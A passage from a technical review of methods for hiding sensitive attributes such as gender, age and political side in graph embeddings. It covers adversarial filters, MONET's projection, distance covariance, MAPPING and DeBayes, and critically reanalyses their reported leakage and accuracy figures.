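The MovieLens-1M data contain about a million ratings by 6,040 users, along with each user's gender, age bracket (one of seven) and occupation (one of 21). Bose and Hamilton learned a vector of 30 numbers for each user and each film, without message passing, and treated each possible rating as a different type of link. They trained on 90% of the ratings and predicted the rest. They trained one model to hide all three attributes and three others to hide one attribute each.

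The table shows how well new probes predicted each attribute. For age and occupation, the F1 score used here equals the share of correct predictions.

| Attribute hidden in training | Gender (AUC) | Age (F1) | Occupation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 0.412 | 0.146 |
| Gender | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.141 |
| Age | 0.541 | 0.333 | 0.108 |
| Occupation | 0.551 | 0.321 | 0.131 |
| All three | 0.511 | 0.313 | 0.121 |
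| Majority guess | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.126 |

Hiding all three attributes brought the gender AUC close to chance, but the RMSE of the predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01. That is a 17% increase, although Bose and Hamilton describe the drop in performance on MovieLens and Reddit as roughly 10%. They don't report the error when every user has the same vector and the best available prediction is each film's average rating. Without that figure, it's unclear how much of each user's taste the embeddings still capture at an RMSE of 1.01.

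Bose and Hamilton report that hiding all three attributes together removed more information than hiding one at a time, which they explain by correlations between the attributes. For gender, the difference is too small to support that conclusion. The AUCs of 0.532 and 0.511 differ by less than one standard error, which is about 0.026 for an AUC near 0.5 on the probe's test set of about 604 users, roughly 30% of them women.

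When only occupation was hidden, gender AUC fell to 0.551, a drop well outside this margin. Correlation between occupation and gender could explain the drop, but so could a general loss of information about users. The differences between women's and men's predicted ratings also shrank sharply. Lost information could explain that too, because a program that predicts each film's average rating for everyone produces no such differences.

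### A probe that does worse than guessing

After the embedding was trained to hide all three attributes, the age probe was right for 31.3% of users, compared with 36.7% for a majority guess. This low score might look like especially strong evidence that the embedding hides age.

No embedding can force a well-trained probe below the majority guess, because the probe can always learn to give the same answer for every user. A score below that level means either that the probe learned patterns in its training users that didn't hold for the test users, or that the test sample was unrepresentative by chance. The standard error is about 0.02, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a shortfall of 0.054. Overfitting is plausible, since the probe had nine layers and only about 5,400 training users.

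A low overall score can also hide serious leakage about a small group. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test users are over 55. A probe that correctly classifies all 60 but only 253 of the other 940 also scores 0.313. It would identify the age group of every user over 55, even though its overall accuracy is worse than a majority guess.

The experiment does show that the patterns behind the original score of 0.412 are gone or that this probe can no longer use them. A better test would compute an AUC for each age bracket against all others. Another would retrain the same probe with the ages shuffled among the users, to measure its score when there is nothing to learn. If the probe did clearly better with the real ages, the embedding would still leak information about age, even if both scores were below 0.367.

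### Reddit and Freebase

For their second experiment, Bose and Hamilton linked Reddit users to the communities in which they had commented during November 2017. Removing nodes with few links left about 366,000 users, 18,000 communities and 7 million links. Reddit has no public record of users' gender or age, so Bose and Hamilton chose ten popular communities and treated whether a user had commented in each one as a separate sensitive attribute.

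Here the attribute is itself a link. If a user's vector is independent of whether the user comments in a given community, no score computed from that vector can predict those comments better than chance, so it can't be used to recommend the community to the right people. The overall loss of accuracy can still be modest, because the test also covers thousands of other communities. Bose and Hamilton found that after adversarial training the attributes were nearly impossible to predict and link prediction was about 10% worse. The combined model hid the attributes less well than separate models did, unlike on MovieLens.

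Bose and Hamilton also used Reddit to test the filters on combinations of sensitive communities that were not used in training. They held out 10% of the combinations and found that leakage was only 0.025 higher on these. In tests with more sensitive communities, the average AUC on held-out combinations was 0.569 for 20 communities and 0.519 for 50. Fifty attributes have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so training can sample only a tiny fraction of them, and the filters must have learned something that carries over to the rest. The two averages cover different communities, so the lower AUC for 50 doesn't show that hiding gets easier with more attributes.

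The third dataset, Freebase15k-237, is a network of 14,940 entities connected by facts. The attributes to hide were the three most common type labels, such as whether an entity is an award nominee. The task was to complete missing facts, scored by mean rank, which is the average position of the right answer in the program's list of candidates.

| Model | Probe AUC for the three labels | Mean rank |
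|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 285 |
| A separate model for each label | 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 | 320 |
| One model hiding all three | 0.77, 0.79, 0.81 | 542 |

The combined model nearly doubled the mean rank and still left the labels easy to predict. Compared with the separate models, it added 222 places to the mean rank and lowered the AUC by at most 0.05. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because each separate model had to hide only one label, but even those models leaked heavily. Bose and Hamilton suggest that the labels are too relevant to the task. Predicting who was nominated for an award, for example, requires information about which kinds of entities receive nominations.

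### Training the GNN itself to hide the attribute

Liao and colleagues, who first released their work as *Graph Adversarial Networks* (2020), dropped the filters and trained a GNN directly against a discriminator. This trains the GNN's own weights to hide the attribute, so a user can't choose a different set of attributes after training.

The method uses gradient reversal. Ordinary training uses the gradient of a loss to change each weight so that the loss falls. A reversal layer between the GNN and the discriminator passes the embedding forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the GNN. The same calculation then improves the discriminator and changes the GNN so that the discriminator does worse.

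Suppose the embedding is a single number z, and the discriminator estimates the probability that someone is a woman as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a woman at z = 0.5, the estimate is 0.62. The discriminator's loss would fall if z rose, so the reversed gradient lowers z. One step of size 1 moves z to 0.12, where the estimate is 0.53. If the discriminator hasn't changed, a second step moves z to −0.35 and the estimate to 0.41. Men who started at −0.5 make the opposite moves and end at 0.35. The groups have now swapped sides, so a discriminator that reverses its rule can again separate them perfectly.

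This chase is one reason adversarial training can be unstable, and it shows why the discriminator has to keep up with the embedding. Bose and Hamilton updated the discriminator five times for each update of the embedding. Liao and colleagues' published algorithm updates it at most once for each step on the main task.

The method has two variants. The total-variation variant uses the prediction loss of an ordinary classifier, which serves as the discriminator. The Wasserstein variant averages the discriminator's output for each group and uses the difference between the highest and lowest averages. After each update, it also clips the discriminator's weights to a fixed range, which limits how steeply the output can change.

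The Wasserstein distance falls gradually as two groups move closer together, so this variant can give the GNN a useful gradient even when a classifier could separate the groups perfectly. After training, a classifier whose output changes sharply between nearby embeddings may still recover the sensitive attribute.

Liao and colleagues tested both variants on MovieLens-1M with two GNN designs, ChebNet and GraphSAGE. Each cell gives the gender AUC, then the RMSE of the predicted ratings.

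| GNN and variant | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet, total variation | 0.707 / 0.852 | 0.642 / 0.881 | 0.532 / 1.280 |
| ChebNet, Wasserstein | 0.707 / 0.852 | 0.605 / 0.872 | 0.526 / 1.258 |
| GraphSAGE, total variation | 0.735 / 0.849 | 0.680 / 0.866 | 0.683 / 0.900 |
| GraphSAGE, Wasserstein | 0.734 / 0.849 | 0.715 / 0.893 | 0.516 / 0.970 |

Hiding gender partially raised the RMSE only slightly. With ChebNet and the Wasserstein variant, a weight of 0.5 moved the AUC for predicting gender about halfway to the chance level of 0.5 and raised the RMSE by 2%. Hiding gender almost completely raised the RMSE by 14% with GraphSAGE and by almost 50% with ChebNet. Liao and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as rather minor, which fits the 2% increase but not the larger ones.

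Neither variant was consistently better. At a weight of 0.5, GraphSAGE leaked less and predicted more accurately with total variation than with Wasserstein. But raising the weight to 4 in the total-variation variant increased the error and did not change the leakage.

Their age and occupation scores look much lower than Bose and Hamilton's because they are macro-F1 scores, which weight all groups equally. If the largest age bracket contains 36.7% of users, always guessing that bracket gives an F1 of 0.54 for it and zero for the other six, for an average of 0.08. The untreated embeddings scored about 0.29. GraphSAGE with the Wasserstein variant and a weight of 4 scored 0.074, close to the score from always guessing the largest bracket.

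### Three runs of one method

Liao and colleagues also ran Bose and Hamilton's method on MovieLens-1M and got a gender AUC of 0.678 with an RMSE of 0.874. The original experiment had an AUC of 0.511 and an RMSE of 1.01. The gap in AUC is far too large to be due to sampling error.

The two results are most likely at different points on the trade-off curve. An RMSE of 0.874 is only 1% above that of the original untreated model, so adversarial training seems to have constrained the embedding only weakly in the rerun. A λ far below 1,000 would have that effect, as would too few discriminator updates. Liao and colleagues report only one result for the method because they mistakenly believe it "does not allow tradeoff tuning". The weight λ tunes the trade-off, and Bose and Hamilton plot both the gender AUC and the RMSE for several values of it.

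ChebNet with the Wasserstein variant had an AUC of 0.605 and an RMSE of 0.872, both better than in the rerun. But the difference between the methods is small when both hide gender almost completely. GraphSAGE with the Wasserstein variant reached an AUC of 0.516 and an RMSE of 0.970, compared with 0.511 and 1.01 in the original experiment, and its untreated model was already slightly more accurate.

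*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (2021) reports a third run of Bose and Hamilton's method, with an AUC of 0.518 and an RMSE of 0.920 when it hides only gender, and 0.539 and 0.919 when it hides all three attributes. The hiding is nearly as effective as in the original, and the error is much lower. However, the probe was linear, so it could have missed leakage that a nine-layer probe would find. On untreated embeddings from a simple recommender, the linear probe's AUC was 0.662, whereas Bose and Hamilton's probe reached 0.712 on theirs. The underlying recommenders also differ, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement is real.

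The same experiments included a method that penalises differences between women's and men's average predicted ratings without directly constraining the embedding. Its RMSE of 0.862 was close to that of the untreated models, but its gender AUC of 0.843 was higher than either of theirs. A plausible reason is that a model can equalise the groups' averages by storing each user's gender in the embedding and correcting for it.

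### When the attribute explains the links

In CiteSeer, a network of 3,327 scientific papers linked by citations, Liao and colleagues hid each paper's document class while predicting which papers are linked. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, so links are predictable in large part because of the class.

Across three GNN designs, each tested with both variants, the link prediction AUC was between 0.73 and 0.90 at λ = 0.75. At λ = 1.5, it was between 0.500 and 0.505 in all six cases, no better than guessing. On MovieLens, gender explains only a little of what people like, so most of the information about taste can stay in the embeddings. On CiteSeer, removing information about a paper's subject also removes much of what helps predict its links.

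That doesn't fully explain an AUC of 0.500. Even among papers on the same subject, some pairs are more likely to be linked than others, and each paper's 3,703 input features should help identify them. An embedding could in principle keep that information and still hide the class, but the training didn't produce one.

In several cases it didn't hide the class either. With a graph convolutional network and the total-variation variant, raising λ from 0.75 to 1.5 lowered the link AUC from 0.867 to 0.500, but the probe's macro-F1 for the class only fell from 0.785 to 0.652. This embedding is worse than giving every paper the same vector, which would also have a link AUC of 0.5 but would reveal nothing about the class. The graph attention network hid the class much better, with a macro-F1 of 0.125 in the Wasserstein variant, but its link predictions were equally useless.

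The pattern is the same but milder on PubMed, a larger citation network. With the graph convolutional network and the total-variation variant, the link AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.818 as λ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, while the macro-F1 for the class fell only from 0.800 to 0.762. On the Freebase network, a weight of 1.5 lowered the main task's score by 9% but the probe's macro-F1 only from 0.682 to 0.630. Bose and Hamilton also had difficulty hiding entity types there.

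### Unstable training

Ideally, a small increase in λ would reduce leakage slightly and raise error slightly. Liao and colleagues found roughly this behaviour on MovieLens-1M with ChebNet up to λ = 10, but results varied more from run to run at higher values. On WN18RR, a network of word meanings, even small values of λ gave erratic results. The probe's macro-F1 for word sense fell from 0.208 to 0.131 at λ = 1, then rose to 0.187 at λ = 1.5, while performance on the main task kept getting worse. On Cora, the Wasserstein variant was steadier than the total-variation variant over five runs.

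A single training run at one weight is therefore weak evidence about what a method can do. A developer needs several runs at each weight.

Lin, Lan and Cao (2025), in *Graph Privacy Funnel*, argue that both Bose and Hamilton's method and Liao and colleagues' depend too heavily on the discriminator's quality. Their alternative has no discriminator. They want an embedding Z that reveals little about the attribute S, contains nothing else that is irrelevant to the task, and still predicts the target Y. If D is the input graph, the information in Z splits into three parts:

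I(D; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(Y; Z | S) + I(D; Z | S, Y).

The first part is leakage, the second is the useful part, which is what Z adds about the target once S is known, and the third is surplus. Minimising leakage plus surplus minus υ times the useful part is equivalent to minimising I(D; Z) − (υ + 1) × I(Y; Z | S). Training can approximate both terms without a second model trained against the first. During training, the program that predicts Y also receives S as an input, so encoding S in the embedding does not improve the prediction.

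Lin and colleagues report that their method gives more stable and accurate predictions than the adversarial methods and better resists attribute inference. Avoiding the discriminator removes a source of instability, but hiding an attribute that the task depends on still reduces utility, so the weight υ still controls a trade-off between utility and leakage.

### Inference from neighbours

An attacker might not need a person's own embedding, because after message passing the neighbours' embeddings can reveal the person's sensitive attribute. On MovieLens-1M, Liao and colleagues found that attackers could predict users' attributes with some success from only the neighbouring nodes' embeddings in an untreated GNN.

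To defend against this, they trained the discriminator to predict one node's attribute from another node's vector. They randomly sampled pairs of nodes a set number of links apart, since finding all such pairs in a large graph would take too long. At low values of λ, this training protected more against attackers who read neighbours' vectors than against those who read the person's own. At higher values, it protected against both. Vectors from further away contained less information about the person, and hiding it reduced accuracy less.

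In a graph of film ratings, a user's immediate neighbours are the films they rated. Bose and Hamilton apply their discriminators only to users' vectors, so a film's vector can still encode whether its audience is mostly women or mostly men. Someone who knows which films a user rated could average those films' vectors to guess the user's gender, even if the user's own vector hides it.

*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* addresses this gap by filtering the films' vectors as well and adding a discriminator whose input is the average of those vectors, weighted by the user's ratings. If a user gave 5 stars to a film with the vector 1 and 1 star to a film with the vector −1, the average is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a GNN as the underlying recommender, this method reduced the gender AUC, as measured by the linear probe, from 0.704 to 0.504 and raised the RMSE by 6%, from 0.856 to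 0.907.

Even this covers only attackers who work from the embeddings. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) infers several sensitive attributes at once by training on other graphs in which the attributes are known, without access to the model under attack. An embedding that defeats every discriminator used in training therefore still can't protect people whose links are available elsewhere.

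## MONET and the removal of linear traces

Adversarial training hides an attribute from an embedding only as well as the discriminator can detect it. Palowitch and Perozzi's *MONET* (2019) replaced the discriminator with a calculation that removes all correlation between the embedding and the attribute. Their *Debiasing Graph Representations via Metadata-Orthogonal Training* (2020) added further tests. Zero correlation can be achieved exactly and is easy to check, but it is much weaker than independence.

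### A separate embedding for the attribute

MONET builds on GloVe, a word-vector method that also works on random walks. Let Cᵢⱼ be the number of times nodes i and j appear near each other on the walks. GloVe gives each node two vectors, U and V, and adjusts them until the dot product Uᵢ·Vⱼ, plus a constant for each node, is close to log Cᵢⱼ. The node's embedding is the sum W = U + V.

Palowitch and Perozzi first gave the sensitive data, which they call metadata, an embedding of its own. A layer of learned weights turns each node's metadata into two more vectors, X and Y, and training minimises

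Σ f(Cᵢⱼ) × (aᵢ + bⱼ + Uᵢ·Vⱼ + Xᵢ·Yⱼ − log Cᵢⱼ)²,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the constants and f sets how much each pair counts. If political blogs mostly link to blogs on their own side, Xᵢ·Yⱼ can account for that pattern and leave W to describe everything else. A developer could then discard Z = X + Y and pass on only W.

But this loss does not prevent W from encoding the pattern. Suppose fitting the counts requires a contribution of +1 from every pair of blogs on the same side and −1 from every mixed pair. Let each blog have one number in W and one in Z, used in both roles. These are u and x for liberal blogs, and −u and −x for conservative ones. A same-side pair then contributes u² + x² and a mixed pair −(u² + x²), so any values with u² + x² = 1 fit perfectly. W reveals nothing about a blog's side if u = 0 and x = 1, but u = 0.6 and x = 0.8 fit equally well, and then the sign of each blog's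 number in W reveals its side.

Palowitch and Perozzi define metadata leakage as ML(Z, W) = ‖ZᵀW‖², the sum of the squared entries of ZᵀW. Each entry comes from one column of Z and one column of W, whose values are multiplied node by node and added up. With four liberal and four conservative blogs, u = 0.6 and x = 0.8, the only entry is 8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 3.84, so the leakage is 3.84² ≈ 14.7.

Their main theorem concerns this leakage after one random training step, under simplifying assumptions about the starting vectors. The starting leakage is n²‖Tᵀβ‖², where n is the number of nodes, T holds the learned weights and β is the average product of a node's metadata and its vector in W. In a large network, one step hardly changes the leakage, so any present at the start persists. The printed bound counts the starting term twice, but the expected leakage still grows with n. The theorem does not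 cover finished training, and its bound is zero if β is zero. The experiments provide stronger evidence that a separate embedding isn't enough.

### The projection

MONET adds a projection at every training step. Let Q be a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Z, which a singular value decomposition provides. MONET then computes

P = I − QQᵀ and W⊥ = PW.

Since ZᵀP = 0, the metadata leakage of W⊥ is exactly zero. In the forward pass, MONET computes the loss from W⊥ instead of W. In the backward pass, it applies the same projection to the proposed update, so the update can't reintroduce what the forward pass removed. The weights that produce Z also change during training, so MONET recalculates Q each time they change.

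When the metadata are group labels, Z can have one column per group, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. The linear combination of these columns closest to a given column of W assigns each node its group's average in that column. The projection therefore subtracts the group's average vector from each member's vector. MONET first transforms the labels with learned weights, but this doesn't change the projection if the transformation can be reversed. Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp later built a group-average projection into a GNN.

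Suppose a one-number embedding places four liberal blogs at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and four conservative blogs at −3, −3, −1 and −1. The sign reveals each blog's side. Subtracting each group's average, 4 for the liberal blogs and −2 for the conservative ones, moves the liberal blogs to −3, −3, 3 and 3 and the conservative blogs to −1, −1, 1 and 1, so both groups now average zero.

### What zero correlation guarantees

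*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from the vectors inside language models, proves that three conditions are equivalent: the groups have equal average vectors, every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the group label, and no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. The third condition covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy. The proof uses the fact that replacing each vector with its group's average can't raise a linear predictor's expected convex loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement gives the predictor the same input for everyone, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

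In the blog example, the best linear probe under cross-entropy therefore gives every blog a probability of 0.5. A probe that squares the number first gets 9 for every liberal blog and 1 for every conservative one, so it separates the two groups perfectly.

A linear score can still treat the groups differently. The rule "choose blogs above 2" selects half the liberal blogs and no conservative ones, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. It also correctly identifies the side of six of the eight blogs, which is possible because the share of wrong answers isn't a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear score can also be informative under AUC when the groups have equal averages. For example, suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while 90% of the other group scores −1 and 10% scores 9. Both groups average zero, but a randomly chosen member of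 the first group outscores a randomly chosen member of the second 90% of the time.

Embeddings with zero metadata leakage can still be correlated with the sensitive attribute. This can't happen when Z has one column for each group, because the columns add up to a constant. But if Z were a single column with 1 for women and 0 for men, the projection would set the women's average to zero and leave the men's unchanged, so a linear probe might still separate them. Centring Z first would prevent this, but the published algorithm doesn't do so.

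Subtracting group averages can also add leakage. In the chess club example, an embedding that is 1 for those who will join and 0 for the rest gives an attacker an advantage of 0.3. The projection subtracts each group's share of joiners, 0.3 for women and 0.6 for men, which leaves women at 0.7 or −0.3 and men at 0.4 or −0.6. The group averages are now equal, but each of the four values belongs to only one gender, so the advantage rises to 1. This happens because the projection uses each person's gender to change that person's vector. LEACE applies the same transformation to every vector regardless of the person's attribute, so it can't add such information.

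He and colleagues prove that a related conflict affects LEACE and any other method that equalises the group averages. Suppose the average vector is m₁ for joiners and m₀ for everyone else, whatever their gender. The men's average then differs from the women's by (0.6 − 0.3) × (m₁ − m₀). The two can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the averages no longer distinguish joiners, or if women and men with the same label have different averages. When the task and the attribute are associated, removing linear traces of the attribute both overall and within each label therefore also removes the linear signal for the task. In their tests on photographs of faces, the attribute remained detectable within labels after LEACE for all four image models.

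### The political-blogs experiment

Palowitch and Perozzi tested MONET on 1,107 US political blogs with 19,034 links, split equally between liberal and conservative. Every method learned 16 numbers per blog from 80 random walks of 40 steps starting at each blog. MONET and the version with only a separate metadata embedding had two more numbers per blog for political side, which weren't given to the probes. The comparison also included FairWalk, which changes how the next node in each walk is chosen, and an adversarial method adapted from Bose and Hamilton's.

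The table combines leakage from the 2020 paper with linear-probe scores from the 2019 version, which tested fewer methods.

| Embedding | Metadata leakage | Linear probe (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 6,559 | 95.9% |
| Adversarial | 4,355 | not tested |
| DeepWalk | 2,684 | 95.6% |
| FairWalk | 2,335 | not tested |
| GloVe with separate metadata | 2,065 | 88.3% |
| Random numbers | 283 | not tested |
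| MONET | 0.013 | 49.3% |

A separate metadata embedding lowered the probe's score by less than eight points, and the projection lowered it to chance. The leakage column does not reliably indicate how much a probe can recover. GloVe has more than twice DeepWalk's leakage but nearly the same probe score, and random numbers, which reveal nothing, have a leakage of 283. Multiplying every vector by 10 would multiply the leakage by 100 without giving an attacker any new information.

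MONET's linear score is also less impressive than it looks, because the projection used the political side of every blog, including those in the probe's test set, so the linear traces had to vanish. A score just below 50% is to be expected. If the averages match over all blogs, any difference between the sides in the training half is roughly reversed in the test half, and a probe that learns it will tend to predict the wrong side. More generally, He and colleagues point out that a linear probe at chance on the data used for erasure is no evidence about new data.

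The non-linear probe, a support vector machine, was a real test because MONET's guarantee doesn't cover it. It detected political side in every learned embedding, but least in MONET's. This favours the projection, although the adversarial result comes from a single adaptation of Bose and Hamilton's method, which has given very different results when implemented by different researchers. The experiment also didn't measure utility. Random numbers, which are useless for any task, did at least as well as MONET on the linear probe.

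### Varying the strength of the projection

Unlike the first experiment, the second measured utility. Palowitch and Perozzi took 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users and simulated an attack on a recommender. A random 5% of users rated a target film and ten others so that the recommender would suggest those ten to people interested in the target. The metadata given to MONET were the number of attackers who had rated each film, but this count included only half of the attackers.

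They counted how many of the ten films were among the target's 20 nearest neighbours. To measure retrieval accuracy, they took the film that each film most often appeared with on the random walks, found its rank by distance in the embedding, and averaged 1/rank, so a film ranked tenth scores 0.1.

In the 2019 version, GloVe let in an average of 9.8 of the ten films, with or without a separate metadata embedding, and MONET let in 1.2. In the 2020 version, MONET let in fewer than one, and its retrieval accuracy was about 8.5 times that of random vectors and similar to DeepWalk's. Another method, from work on gender bias in word vectors, removes a single "attack" direction. It retrieved films more accurately than MONET but let in about 7.5 of the ten. MONET took 442 seconds to train, compared with 357 for GloVe.

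Palowitch and Perozzi traced the trade-off by replacing the projection with P = I − λQQᵀ, where λ = 1 is the full projection and λ = 0 leaves only the separate metadata embedding. Lower values of λ improved retrieval but also let more attacked films into the results. The full projection may harm retrieval only a little here because the attack directly involved only 11 of the 1,682 films. Hiding an attribute that shapes every user's taste could harm it more.

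With group labels, applying the weaker projection once subtracts only a fraction λ of each group's average, which doesn't necessarily hide the same fraction of the attribute. If every liberal blog is embedded at 1 and every conservative blog at −1, λ = 0.5 moves them to 0.5 and −0.5, and a linear probe still separates them perfectly, as it would at λ = 0.99.

### Distance covariance

A penalty meant to enforce full independence has to detect differences in spread as well as in averages. Distance covariance does this by measuring whether nodes with distant embeddings also tend to have different attributes. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) showed that its normalised form, distance correlation, is zero only if the two variables are independent.

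For a sample of n nodes, let aₖₗ be the distance between the embeddings of nodes k and l, and bₖₗ the distance between their attributes. Subtracting the row average and the column average from each aₖₗ and adding the overall average gives Aₖₗ, and the same steps turn bₖₗ into Bₖₗ. The squared distance covariance is

(1/n²) × Σ AₖₗBₖₗ.

For two groups of equal size, labelled 0 and 1, this simplifies to (2d₀₁ − d₀ − d₁)/8, where d₀₁ is the average distance between members of different groups and d₀ and d₁ are the average distances within each group, including each node's zero distance to itself. After the projection in the blog example, the average distance is 3 between the groups, 3 among liberal blogs and 1 among conservative ones. The squared distance covariance is therefore (6 − 3 − 1)/8 = 0.25, down from 1 before the projection, although the ordinary covariance is now zero.

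The guarantee applies to the whole population, but in a sample, chance differences usually make the value positive even when the variables are independent. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, prove that the sample value approaches the true one as the sample grows, which matters because training often uses small batches. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses a corrected estimate that averages zero when the variables are independent.

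*Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) found that the sample distance covariance detects only linear dependence when there are many dimensions and comparatively few samples. This is probably not a problem for sixteen-dimensional embeddings of a thousand blogs, but it might be for a small batch of vectors with several hundred dimensions, in which case the penalty would offer little more than MONET's projection does.

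### MAPPING

*MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024) uses distance covariance to clean a graph before GNN training. It first deletes input features that have a very high distance correlation with the sensitive attribute, along with features that are closely related to the attribute and contribute little to the task. It then learns a weight for each remaining feature. The loss penalises changes to the features, their distance covariance with the attribute, and the success of a discriminator.

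MAPPING next gives every link a weight and trains a one-layer GNN to predict the task label, with a penalty on the distance covariance between the predictions and the sensitive attribute. It then deletes links whose weight falls below a threshold. The developer can train any GNN on the resulting graph.

These penalties apply to the input features and to one model's predictions, so they don't guarantee that a later GNN's embeddings are independent of the attribute. Shrinking the features also lowers the feature penalty without removing any information about the attribute. Dividing the numbers in the blog example by 100 reduces the squared distance covariance from 0.25 to 0.0025, but a probe can multiply them by 100 again. The penalty on changing the features discourages such shrinking but doesn't rule it out. Distance correlation avoids this problem by adjusting for scale, but MAPPING uses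 it only to choose which features to delete.

Song and Palanisamy tested MAPPING on three datasets about credit and bail decisions. With a graph convolutional network, the results before and after cleaning were:

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, gender | 72.0% → 70.8% | 0.743 → 0.709 | 0.314 → 0.045 |
| Recidivism, race | 87.5% → 88.9% | 0.911 → 0.933 | 0.093 → 0.028 |
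| Credit, age | 76.2% → 76.7% | 0.733 → 0.733 | 0.090 → 0.014 |

The parity gap fell by more than two thirds on every dataset, and accuracy fell only on German. Song and Palanisamy attribute the gains to removing uninformative features and noisy links. The effect on accuracy depends on the GNN, however. With a design called GIN, accuracy on Recidivism fell from 87.6% to 82.7%.

Most of the improvement on German came from the feature steps. The parity gap was 0.257 without them, compared with 0.059 without the link steps. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance covariance, because the feature steps also include deletion and adversarial training.

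A large fall in distance correlation may give little protection against leakage. In a preliminary test on artificial data, simple cleaning of features and links lowered the distance correlation with two sensitive attributes by almost 50% and 40%, but it lowered the accuracy of an attacker who knew some people's attributes by only about 10%. Calculating distance correlation also requires comparing every pair of nodes, which means 900 million distances for the 30,000 people in the Credit dataset, although a faster method exists when each node has a single number, such as a prediction.

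*Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) introduces FairSAD, which also divides each node's embedding into components and uses distance correlation to keep them independent. But its formula compares only numbers in the same position in each component. If one component is (x, y) and another is (y, x), with x and y independent, every comparison gives zero, even though each component completely determines the other.

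## DeBayes and a prior that already contains the group pattern

MONET needs its projection because it trains the metadata embedding and the main embedding together, which can leave part of the group pattern in the main embedding. DeBayes (Buyl and De Bie, 2020) calculates the group pattern first and holds it fixed while training the embedding. Repeating the pattern in the embedding then makes the fit worse, so training discourages it.

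### Conditional network embedding

DeBayes builds on conditional network embedding (CNE), a method from *Conditional Network Embeddings* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2018). CNE combines the embedding with a prior, which gives each possible link a probability before any vectors exist. In the paper's example, a company's employees belong to departments and also work on projects. If the prior already describes the departments, the embedding can mainly represent the project teams.

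The developer chooses which counts the prior must match, such as each node's number of links. CNE then takes the highest-entropy distribution whose expected counts match, so the prior contains no other pattern. This gives each pair of nodes a separate probability Pᵢⱼ.

The vectors adjust these probabilities. CNE assumes that distances between linked nodes follow the right half of a bell curve with spread 1, and that distances between unlinked nodes follow a wider one, with spread 2 in most of the experiments. If N₁ and N₂ are the two densities, Bayes' rule gives

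P(link | distance d) = Pᵢⱼ N₁(d) / (Pᵢⱼ N₁(d) + (1 − Pᵢⱼ) N₂(d)).

With these spreads, the odds of a link are the prior odds times 2e^(−3d²/8). A distance of 0 doubles the odds, a distance of 1.36 leaves them unchanged, and a distance of 2 more than halves them. Training moves the vectors to make the observed graph as probable as possible.

Suppose a network of political blogs has equal numbers of same-side and mixed pairs, and that 20% of same-side pairs and 5% of mixed pairs are linked. For simplicity, assume all pairs of one kind are equally far apart. If the prior gives every pair the overall link rate of 0.125, the best fit places same-side pairs 0.60 apart and mixed pairs 2.12 apart, so the embedding separates the two sides. If the prior instead gives same-side pairs 0.20 and mixed pairs 0.05, the best distance is 1.36 for both kinds, and the embedding no longer separates the sides.

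### One prior for training, another for prediction

The training prior in DeBayes matches each node's expected number of links to each group with the actual number. In the school network, Carla's expected numbers would be three female friends and one male friend. Because all the women are friends with one another, and so are the men, these counts determine every same-gender friendship. They also rule out all mixed pairs except the four that join Carla or Dina to Emil or Finn, each of which gets a probability of 0.5. The embedding only has to record that Carla's male friend is Finn and Dina's is Emil.

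Buyl and De Bie warn that if the counts determine the whole graph, the embedding has little left to encode. A developer can hide several attributes by adding counts for each, but every value needs its own counts, so exact ages would require too many counts.

Predicting links with the training prior would bring the group pattern back. DeBayes therefore replaces it after training with a prior that matches only each node's total number of links. In the blog example, the four possible combinations give these link probabilities:

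| Prior in training | Prior in prediction | Same-side pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores groups | Ignores groups | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Contains groups | Contains groups | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Contains groups | Ignores groups | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Ignores groups | Contains groups | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The first row is ordinary CNE, where the embedding contains the group pattern. In the second row, the prior contains it instead. The third row, DeBayes, uses the same embedding as the second, so a developer can turn fairness on or off without retraining. The last combination counts the pattern twice and exaggerates it.

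The prediction prior ignores groups only if a node's number of links is unrelated to its group. If women have twice as many friends as men, a prior that matches those numbers gives pairs of women a higher link probability. Buyl and De Bie suggest matching only the total number of links in the graph in such cases, though this may reduce accuracy. When Kang and colleagues tested ordinary CNE with this simpler prior, its link prediction AUC was 0.842 instead of 0.916 on a network of words from Wikipedia, but hardly changed on a Facebook network.

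The training prior is also limited because it contains only counts. Suppose researchers mostly write papers in small teams within one continent. The prior can record that an author has three European co-authors, but not which three. The embedding still has to place team members close together, so a probe trained on the continents of some members can predict those of the others.

### Results on co-authors and film viewers

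Buyl and De Bie tested DeBayes on two networks. The first, from the computer science bibliography DBLP, links 3,980 authors who have written papers together, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of each author's institution. The second, MovieLens-100k, links users to the films they rated and ignores the star ratings. Its sensitive attributes are gender, age bracket and occupation. In each of ten runs, they trained on about 80% of the links and tested on the rest plus an equal number of unlinked pairs. They measured leakage with a linear probe and a support vector machine.

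On MovieLens-100k, both probes fell to near chance for all three attributes, and link prediction AUC fell only a little. On DBLP, the support vector machine could still separate authors by continent. Small teams are a plausible reason, since DBLP authors average only 3.5 co-authors. In MovieLens-100k, users link only to films, so the embedding doesn't need to place groups of linked users close together.

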